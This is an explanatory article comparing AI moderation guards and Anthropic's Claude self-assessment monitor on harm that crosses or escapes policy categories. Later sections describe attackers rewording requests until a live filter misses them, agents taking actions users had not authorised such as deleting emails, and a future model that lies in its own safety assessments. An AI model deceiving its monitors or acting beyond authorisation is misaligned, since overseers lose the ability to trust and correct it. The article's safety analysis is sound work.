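That is a clear improvement on this test. But if an operator asks only about physical violence, the earlier version would have accidentally stopped about half of the texts about neighbouring harms, while the final version stops about one in eight. As a guard gets better at separating neighbouring harms, the operator depends more on asking about every relevant one.

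Shieldstral needs a separate run for each question, and the false alarms add up as they do under the any-category rule. If each question wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and the errors were independent, 52 questions would flag 41% of them. Twelve broad questions, one for each of the test's top-level categories, would flag 11%. Broad questions also seem to work about as well as narrow ones. Shieldstral's F1 was 0.954 for cybercrime as a whole and 0.857 for sexual abuse.

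Calvi and colleagues also trained Shieldstral on the most general question, whether the content is harmful at all. An operator could add that question to catch what the specific ones miss. The sibling test can't show how well this would work, because every text in it is harmful. The test also doesn't cover category splitting, because its designers chose categories that don't overlap and each text belongs to exactly one. That excludes texts that are slightly hateful and slightly threatening.

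### Harm that no rule covers

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that because SingGuard's verdict is bound to the active policy, "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe". They trained the model to follow the active policy by showing it the same content under different policies, and they determined the correct label separately for each one. Content labeled unsafe was relabeled safe when they narrowed the rule it broke or added an exemption.

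They then tested it on 2,000 items, 500 each of four kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the general model Qwen3-VL-8B for comparison.

| Content and policy | Correct answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast mode | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally unsafe, and a new rule covers it | unsafe | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Normally safe, and no rule covers it | safe | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
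| Normally unsafe, but no active rule covers it | safe | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Normally safe, but a new rule prohibits it | unsafe | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| **Average** | | 64.7 | 72.0 | 74.2 |

The third row matters most for content that falls between categories. In slow mode, SingGuard passed 72.2% of the harmful items that no active rule covered, which the test counts as successes. The 27.8% that it flagged count as errors, although many operators would want them stopped. The general model passed slightly more of these items, so SingGuard's training did not create this behaviour. SingGuard's gains came from enforcing rules that were in the policy.

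SingGuard comes with a default policy that covers more than 80 kinds of risk. Operators who add rules to it keep that coverage, but those who replace it with a short list of their own are more likely to miss harmful content.

Written policies can also deliberately allow some harmful content. Song and colleagues include a basic speech policy for public platforms that blocks hate speech, profanity and sexual advertising but expressly allows text with typical signs of a scam. Under this policy, a guard that blocks an image advertising a fake prize has made a mistake, unless another active policy prohibits the image.

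Their benchmark also requires a guard that blocks an image to name the category the image violates, which was already difficult for Llama Guard. In the worked examples, a block with no accepted category counts as an error even if blocking was right. In one example, several models mistook a privacy violation for a nudity violation. That answer would block the image under the current policy, but it would fail once the operator relaxed the nudity rule. The benchmark's main scores, however, count only the decision to block or pass.

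### How well guards follow an unfamiliar policy

A guard that reacts to anything that looks risky can seem to follow a policy. To test for this, Song and colleagues showed models the same image under different policies. Their benchmark has 2,000 items but only 265 images, and all but three of the images are acceptable in some items and prohibited in others. The correct answers come from applying fixed rules to a list of facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting. Each item combines seven policies, one per category, and the image counts as unsafe if any of them prohibits it.

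The Policy Shift Score (PSS) uses pairs of items with the same image and category but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both items correctly. F1 can overrate a model that blocks everything. Since half of the items should be blocked, such a model would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, but a PSS of 0.

| Model | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
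| Llama Guard 4 | 0.196 | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.206 | 4.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 0.592 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.706 | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.769 | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never changed its answer correctly when the policy changed. Song and colleagues built their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further. It was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 89% for people who took the same test without seeing the answers.

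Most of its improvement over Qwen2.5-VL-7B came from a first stage of training, in which the researchers shuffled the order and labels of the policies so that the model had to read them. That stage raised the F1 from 0.206 to 0.729. A second stage, on matched pairs, raised it to 0.769, and the whole gain was on policies that the guard had not seen in training. For each image in this stage, the researchers chose one policy that blocks it and one that allows it, and added a penalty to the training:

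penalty = max(0, m − [s(block | strict policy) − s(block | lenient policy)]).

Here s is the model's score for blocking, and m is the gap the researchers want between the scores under the two policies. If m were 0.3 and the scores were 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty would be 0.2, and training would push the scores apart. It wouldn't matter how alarming the image looked, because both scores are for the same image. When the researchers ran the second stage without this penalty, the guard's F1 was 0.592, lower than after the first stage.

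PolicyShiftGuard-7B still failed badly on one policy. Half of the benchmark uses policies that were not in the guard's training data, and the only privacy policy in that half is the bank's, which blocks everything except identity documents and cards. The guard was right on 15.3% of the privacy items, compared with 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Every privacy policy in the guard's training data had blocked identity documents, so it had probably learned what privacy policies usually prohibit and applied that instead of the policy it was given.

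SingGuard has a milder form of the same problem. When a new rule prohibited something that is normally acceptable, it enforced the rule only 57.0% of the time in slow mode. An operator who relies on a written policy can therefore miss harm either because no rule covers it or because the guard fails to enforce a rule that does. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can also make SingGuard's judgements inconsistent. An operator would be wise to test a new rule, especially an unusual one, on both content it should prohibit and content it should allow before switching it on.

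### Lookalikes and missing categories

A guard's training examples affect what it learns to tell apart. Shieldstral's sibling pairs contrast one harm with another, whereas the guard described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the US company Astroware AI, learned mainly from contrasts between harmful and harmless requests. Its developers wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless requests on the same topic in much the same vocabulary, changing only the user's intent or the framing. For example, a request to write malware might be paired with a defender's question about how to recognise it.

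Training a guard on such pairs helps with part of the problem. The guard is less likely to block a nurse or a journalist for using an alarming word, and it doesn't learn to answer "no" to one harm because the text contains another. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard had an average F1 of 0.909. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels.

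HaloGuard is less flexible than the other guards, however. Its developers used its constitution to generate the training data. In use, the guard receives a user's prompt and returns a verdict and a category from that constitution, so it suits operators whose policy is close to Astroware's. Lookalike training may also create a weakness. If the harmless example in a pair differs only in its framing, the model may learn to associate harmlessness with framings that an attacker can copy, such as a claim to be a teacher. The developers add adversarial examples to the training data, which should help, but the benchmark averages don't measure this kind of disguise separately.

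In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard to recognise when harmful content fits none of the categories it has been given, and to suggest a name for the missing one. They removed categories at random during training. If the right category was gone, the model received half a point for recognising this and up to half a point more for a name that resembled the original or one of its synonyms.

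For the test, Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories from each of five taxonomies and used seven sets of harmful items. ProGuard-7B had to tell whether each item fit one of the remaining categories, and its F1 ranged from 0.569 to 0.679. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, mostly did worse because they tended to force items into the remaining categories. But if half of the items had lost their category, a model that always answered "none of these" would have had an F1 of 0.67. The true share may have differed between sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests ProGuard is far from reliable.

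It was less successful at naming the missing category. Its average score ranged from 6.0 to 32.6 out of 100 across the seven sets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on two of them. The scoring is strict, since a name gets zero unless it is close enough to the original. In a separate check, experts agreed more than 80% of the time with how the scoring ranked suggested names, so the low scores probably reflect poor names and not just the scoring method.

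The test also starts from content already known to be harmful. It measures whether the model notices a missing category, but an operator first needs to notice the harm. If the operator only wants to block harmful content, forcing an item into the wrong category does little damage. ProGuard's ability to notice missing categories would be more useful to the people who maintain a policy. If a guard put hundreds of items a week outside the taxonomy, they could read a sample to find out which rule was missing, even if most of the suggested category names were poor.

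### Choosing between fidelity and coverage

Following the given policy closely matters most for operators whose legitimate content looks harmful to outsiders. A forum for people recovering from self-harm, for example, has to let members describe what they have been through. A guard that reacts to anything alarming would block the conversations the forum exists for, and could hurt members by silencing them at a bad moment. Security researchers, newsrooms and medical archives have a similar problem. Companies that sell moderation to many clients also need guards that follow the given policy, because each client expects moderation to follow its own rules.

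Coverage matters more when an operator can't foresee what users will send and a single miss could do serious damage, as with a general-purpose assistant open to the public or a service for children. Small operators also have reason to prefer broad coverage, even if their content is ordinary, because few have staff who can write dozens of precise rules and keep them up to date. For them, a broad default policy is safer than a short one of their own.

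If the recovery forum's policy has detailed rules about self-harm but none about adults who seek out vulnerable teenagers, a guard that applies it perfectly will let through a message from such an adult. The forum could add a general question about harm, which worked well in the BELLS-O tests, but here it would also flag many members' accounts of self-harm. It would make more sense to block only posts that break the specific rules, and to send posts that only the general question flags to a moderator. An overall harm score could replace the general question.

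That arrangement needs enough moderators to read what the general question flags. A forum with two volunteers may have to use it only for first messages between strangers.

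## Scoring overall harm: SafetyAnalyst and Anthropic's self-assessment

To catch harm that its rules don't cover, an operator needs a way to judge how harmful a text is overall. SafetyAnalyst, a research system first posted in 2024, lists the likely consequences of answering a request and adds them up. Self-assessment, which Anthropic described in October 2026, has Claude review each conversation just after it replies. Both systems still sort harm into categories, but neither requires any single category's score to pass its own threshold.

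### From a request to a list of consequences

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, start with a user's request and suppose that an AI answers it helpfully and in detail. A language model lists everyone the answer could affect, the actions that could harm each of them, and the effects of each action. It then does the same for benefits. Every effect gets three ratings:

| Rating | Levels |
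|---|---|
| Likelihood | low (under 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (over 70%) |
| Extent | minor, significant, substantial or major, from isolated and reversible to systemic and irreversible |
| Immediacy | immediate or downstream |

The result is a "harm-benefit tree". In one example, the user asks what set off the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and the people affected include the user, survivors and their families, and historians. The entries include a low chance that the user will be briefly upset and a high chance that they will learn something accurate. Explaining the genocide does little harm, even though the subject is extremely violent.

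Ordinary moderation taxonomies list prohibited actions, such as fraud or defamation. SafetyAnalyst classifies both harmful actions and their effects. It sorts actions into 16 broad categories from AIR 2024, a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from government rules and company policies. It sorts effects into 15 types, including death, financial loss, social rejection and damage to ecosystems. Li and colleagues based these types on what the philosophers Bernard Gert and John Rawls considered basic goods. Classifying effects helps with content on the border between categories, because a scam that costs someone their savings has the same effect whether a model files it under fraud, deception or harmful advice.

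Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the training data, which covers 18,901 prompts. The researchers trained two copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, one to write the harm trees and one to write the benefit trees. They also trained both on 13,838 disguised requests, each matched with the tree for its plain version. This should teach the models to list the consequences of what the user really wants, even when the request is disguised.

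### Adding up harms from two categories

SafetyAnalyst turns the tree into a harmfulness score, H, by giving every effect a number and adding the numbers:

H = ∑ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy).

The sum covers every effect of every action on every person or group. The weights for harms lie between 0 and 1. Benefits have −1 in place of an action weight, so they lower the score. The discount γ reduces how much benefits count, and a second discount reduces how much later effects count. The system classifies a request as unsafe if H is above 0. It has 28 adjustable weights: 16 for the categories of harmful action, ten for likelihood and extent, and two discounts.

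Suppose a user asks for a comic sketch for a club newsletter that mocks a neighbour's religion and names her street. The weights here are invented. Hate has a weight of 0.20 and privacy 0.50. A medium likelihood counts as 0.4, a later effect counts as 0.8, γ for benefits is 0.08, and every other factor is 1.

| Who is affected | Effect | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | humiliation (hate) | 0.20 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.20 |
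| Neighbour | strangers may turn up at her home (privacy) | 0.50 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| User | enjoys the sketch | 0.08 × −1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | −0.08 |
| Readers | amusement | 0.08 × −1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | −0.08 |
| Club | fills a page | 0.08 × −1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | −0.08 |
| **Total** | | | **0.12** |

The total would be −0.04 without the street name and −0.08 without the mockery, so either version would pass. Together the two harms outweigh the benefits and SafetyAnalyst would flag the sketch, so an overall score could catch harm split across policy categories.

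Adding makes more sense here than it does for a classifier's overlapping category scores, because humiliation and unwanted visitors are two separate harms to the same woman. But if the tree lists a scam once as deception and again as criminal activity, the formula counts the victim's lost savings twice.

The score also depends on how many harmful effects the model lists. Multiplying the averages that Li and colleagues report gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 90 for a harmless one. A model that wrote longer lists would produce a higher score for the same request, so an operator who replaced the model would probably have to refit the weights.

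### What the fitted weights reward

Li and colleagues chose the weights that best separated 250 harmful prompts from 250 benign ones in WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. On 300 other prompts from the same dataset, the system had an F1 of 0.888.

Harms that are both likely and immediate dominate the fitted score. Low-likelihood effects count for almost nothing. Minor harms also have a weight close to zero, but the three higher levels of extent all have the same weight. A beneficial effect counts 7.59% as much as a harmful one. The researchers suspect that the people or models that labelled WildJailbreak paid too little attention to the benefits of a helpful answer.

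These weights would be hard to defend as a theory of harm. An irreversible catastrophe counts no more than a serious injury that doctors can treat, and an unlikely catastrophe hardly counts. The formula also has no weight for the type of effect, so a death and a ruined reputation can contribute equally. An operator would have to set the weights differently for subjects such as biological weapons, where the main worry is a small chance of enormous harm.

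The researchers also tested which ratings matter by randomly shuffling one kind at a time. On WildJailbreak, shuffling the likelihoods lowered F1 from 0.888 to 0.766. Shuffling the benefits lowered it only to 0.885, and shuffling immediacy raised it slightly, to 0.893. The immediacy ratings therefore did not improve the verdicts, even though immediate effects may dominate the total.

Shuffling the action categories lowered F1 by only 1.4 points, to 0.874, which is encouraging for a system meant to withstand category shift. If a model mislabels hate as defamation, the harm still counts toward the total, and the verdict will usually be the same.

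It also means the data provide little evidence about how much each category should weigh. Defamation ended up with the highest weight, above harm to children and self-harm. With only 250 harmful prompts and 16 categories, this may be an accident of the sample. An operator could lower the weight for defamation on principle and probably lose little accuracy.

Li and colleagues regard this kind of adjustment as one of the system's main advantages. An operator can change a weight by hand or fit all the weights to labels from its own users. In the paper's example, a user asks how phishing scams work, and the request barely passes with a score of −0.05. A service for vulnerable people could block it by raising the weight for deception.

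The same case shows that the entries need checking. The largest harm, at 0.21, is damage to the social standing of people at risk of phishing. Their financial losses contribute only 0.07, because the model rated those losses less likely. The three largest benefits contribute −0.13 each, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.59% figure. Li and colleagues suggest that a service for businesses could raise the weight for financial loss, but none of the 28 weights applies to a type of effect such as financial loss, so someone would have to add one.

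### Harms missing from the list

Changing the weights can't make up for a harm that the model never lists. One test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months old. Honey can give infants botulism, a rare but dangerous illness. SafetyAnalyst failed to identify any physical harm to the babies. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of an inadequate tree and recommend better and more varied training data.

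Better data might not have been enough, because botulism is uncommon even among babies who eat honey. A complete tree might have rated it unlikely, and the fitted weights would then have given it almost no effect on the score.

SafetyAnalyst's trees can also include implausible harms. Online workers who reviewed them found 76.5% of the affected people and groups plausible, but only 54.4% of the harmful effects. The paper describes this as broad agreement, which is generous because the system adds the effects together, including the implausible ones. The workers rated only what the model had written, so the test did not measure how many harms were missing.

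### SafetyAnalyst against other guards

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with nine earlier guards and with GPT-4, which they asked to classify each prompt. The table shows F1 scores for five of the systems on the larger tests, along with the average over all the tests.

| System | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, disguised | AIR-Bench | SORRY-Bench | Average, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
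| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 0.816 | 0.845 | 0.782 | 0.816 |
| SafetyAnalyst | 0.909 | 0.796 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.812 |
| WildGuard | 0.917 | 0.855 | 0.876 | 0.582 | 0.717 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.867 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.591 | 0.646 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.163 | 0.068 | 0.465 | 0.429 | 0.411 |

SafetyAnalyst beat every dedicated guard on average and nearly matched GPT-4. OpenAI's endpoint scored low partly because it is designed to detect harmful content in a text, while these tests require judging whether a request would be unsafe to answer.

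The average overstates SafetyAnalyst's advantage over WildGuard, though. Most of the lead comes from SORRY-Bench, which has 9,450 of the 17,159 prompts, including many in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil that WildGuard missed. If each column of the full results counted equally, WildGuard would be slightly ahead, at 0.870 against 0.866.

About 90% of the weight also comes from tests that contain only harmful prompts, on which a system that blocked everything would have a perfect F1. SafetyAnalyst's 0.754 on SORRY-Bench corresponds to a recall of about 61%, and WildGuard's 0.582 to about 41%. WildGuardTest is the only test that also includes harmless prompts, and SafetyAnalyst came third there among these five systems, behind GPT-4 and WildGuard. The comparison therefore offers little reason to think that listing consequences works better than asking a good general model whether a prompt is harmful,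 though it isn't evidence that the method works badly.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports a similar result for that simple approach. In its tests, asking general models whether a question was harmful worked far better than using specialised guards. The later BELLS-O tests also suggested that asking general models works better.

SafetyAnalyst adds a record of how it reached its verdict, but producing that record takes time. A verdict took 6.12 seconds on average, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard on the same hardware. Running SafetyAnalyst's two small models in parallel would halve the time. Li and colleagues recommend the system for cases where a clear explanation matters more than the amount of computation.

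### How Claude reviews a conversation

Anthropic's method takes much less computing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports five things:

1. whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
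2. what kind of harm it involves
3. how urgently a person should review it
4. whether Claude refused
5. what led to the assessment, in one sentence

The first and third answers serve as an overall harm score. In principle, a request can get a high priority even if Claude is unsure of its category.

Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory, whereas a separate guard would have to process everything again. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model, while some separate classifiers use almost a quarter. The assessment is not visible to users, or to Claude later in the conversation.

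凤凰网 describes two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read Anthropic's full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from the assessments, so it did not learn to produce the harmful messages it was reviewing. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for a valid format, a correct verdict, the right category and subcategory, a correct statement of whether Claude had refused, and a priority close to the stronger model's.

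On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with another model, so the percentages don't account for misuse that both models missed. 凤凰网 notes that the training has the same weakness, because a student model that learns from a stronger model's assessments also learns its blind spots.

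凤凰网 reports that in tests on four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment should therefore improve as Claude does, without anyone having to build a better guard for each new model.

### Misuse that other methods had missed

Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment in one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September, it exposed a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It also detected attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models.

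The first two of these are impressive finds, but we learn little from them about harm that falls between categories. Child abuse and fraud appear in almost every taxonomy, so the other methods missed this misuse for some reason other than a missing category.

Anthropic's self-assessment also recorded cases closer to the problem, in which Claude, working as an agent, did things that the user had not authorised. An agent can do this without producing any prohibited text, as in the case of the agent that deleted a user's emails. A model that has followed the whole task at least has access to the user's request.

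凤凰网 reports that in another test, the researchers removed all cases of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training examples, and recall on the missing kind hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed between 80% and over 90%. A detector with a separate head for each category could not do this, because it would have no head for the missing one. But Claude had surely read about fraud elsewhere in its training and knew that it was wrong, so a truly new kind of harm would be a harder test.

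Self-assessment has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. The natural way is to look for conversations that Claude flags but a category classifier passes. Once a reviewer confirms that the classifier was wrong, the conversation can be used as a training example. This works as long as Claude is right often enough to be worth the reviewers' time. The category classifier then gets better at recognising cases near the edge of its category, and it remains the part of the system that blocks requests.

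### Why it does not block anything

Self-assessment works badly as a live filter. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested it this way, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who are blocked know they have been noticed, and they can change the wording until they get through.

Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. This also helps against decomposition, unless the attacker uses unlinked accounts.

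The biggest customers will collect the most false flags, so the system would have to adjust for each customer's traffic volume, or it would always be investigating the biggest ones.

Background review also cannot prevent the first harm, because it happens after Claude has answered. It is useful for stopping later requests. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic still relies on separate classifiers that can stop Fable 5 from answering. It lists offline monitoring, access controls and safety training as further layers of protection.

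### Can a model that was fooled report itself?

A prompt that gets Claude to help with something harmful may also lead it to judge that helping was safe. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. Small moderation models understand less, but they have not been misled by the prompt that misled the main model. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, along with fixed controls that a model cannot override.

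There is good evidence that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still help with it. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. The models that helped with research misconduct showed the same gap between judging and helping. In all these cases the model gave its verdict separately from its answer, which is easier than judging a conversation in which it has already been persuaded. Still, if a model helped only because it never considered the harm, instructing it to assess the conversation addresses that problem.

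The instruction is less useful when the user has lied about the facts. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign claimed to be security testers. If Claude believed them while it worked, it would have had little reason to doubt them a moment later. An independent guard would not necessarily do better, because it would read the same claim in the same conversation. O'Shei's objection is more worrying for jailbreaks that exploit a peculiarity of one model, because a different model might not have it.

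Facts from outside the conversation can help in these cases. For legitimate security research, 凤凰网 describes an option where an administrator adds a note to the assessment instruction naming the systems a tester may attack. Claude then accepts work on those systems and flags attacks on any others, so permission no longer depends on what the tester says.

The 54% success rate against the live filter is the most direct evidence on persuasion, and it is mixed. Attackers who could see when they were blocked often found a version of the request that got both an answer and an assessment that didn't flag it. Keeping the assessments secret removes that feedback but does not make any single assessment harder to fool.

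Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as one additional layer of defence, which is a reasonable answer to the objection. Other layers may catch the attacks it misses, and the harm it has already uncovered would otherwise have continued. The defence is weaker when Claude itself is the problem. As 凤凰网 points out, a future model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessments. Reports of an agent's unauthorised actions are therefore useful, but their absence would prove little.

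### Explaining and disputing a score

People do not agree well on a single number for harm. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral researchers rate answers to 173 dangerous scientific questions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was only 0.568 for overall harmfulness, compared with 0.811 for whether someone could carry out the instructions and 0.768 for how much the answer added to public knowledge.

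When the researchers calculated one score from the separate ratings, alpha rose to 0.832, so a single score can be consistent if it has clear parts. The experts seem to have disagreed mainly about how to weigh a detailed answer with mild consequences against a vague one with terrible consequences. A fixed formula weighs them the same way every time, but that consistency doesn't show that the formula is right.

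This favours SafetyAnalyst's approach, which also rates the parts before combining them. Claude's review priority is closer to an overall impression. The comparison is loose, because the experts judged scientific answers and a model may be more consistent than three people.

SafetyAnalyst calculates its verdict from the tree, so if a user appeals, the operator can point to the effects that contributed most. Li and colleagues contrast this with guards whose written explanations may be unrelated to how they reached their verdicts. But the tree does not show why the model listed those effects, and few users could check a couple of hundred entries. An operator would have to choose the main effects and say which rule they break.

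Self-assessment at least provides a category and a sentence of explanation, which a human reviewer can use. But the model may have made up the explanation to fit its verdict, as SingGuard's developers found with their own guard. Users never see the explanation, so they cannot correct it, and a customer whose account comes under review depends on the reviewer to read the original conversation. Similarly, O'Shei points out that a company that relies on Claude would have no independent check if its compliance staff depended entirely on the provider's assessments.

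Li and colleagues accept that adding up harms and benefits is not enough for safe decisions. They write that some values cannot be measured on one scale, and that some actions may matter apart from their effects. Many people would say this of sexual content involving children, which the law prohibits regardless of any benefits. An operator can handle such cases with a separate rule that applies whatever the total. This brings back a policy category, but only where the operator has decided that no trade-off is acceptable.

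### Tests on content that crosses categories

There are no published results for either system on content that someone deliberately moved or split between policy categories. The closest test of SafetyAnalyst is the persuasion part of SORRY-Bench, where requests appeal to an authority or an expert, or misrepresent their purpose. These tactics shift a request towards a permitted use, and SafetyAnalyst was the most robust of the four systems compared in detail, which included GPT-4. On WildGuardTest, disguising the requests lowered SafetyAnalyst's F1 by 11 points, compared with 6 for WildGuard and 25 for Llama Guard 3. Learning to list the consequences of a disguised request therefore seems to help with some disguises more than others.

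The only reason to expect SafetyAnalyst to catch category splitting is its formula, which adds two moderate harms together if the model identifies both and rates them as likely. In the newsletter example, if the model rated the chance of strangers turning up as low, the privacy harm would fall almost to zero and the sketch would pass.

Claude's assessment has no formula that would show how it handles mixed harms. It could recognise a mixed harm that no rule describes, or it could look for the nearest familiar category and find none that fits well. Its training rewarded it for naming the right category and subcategory as well as for the verdict, which might encourage it to look for a familiar category. The experiments that removed fraud or cyberattacks from the training examples do not settle this, because each tested a whole kind of harm that people already recognise.
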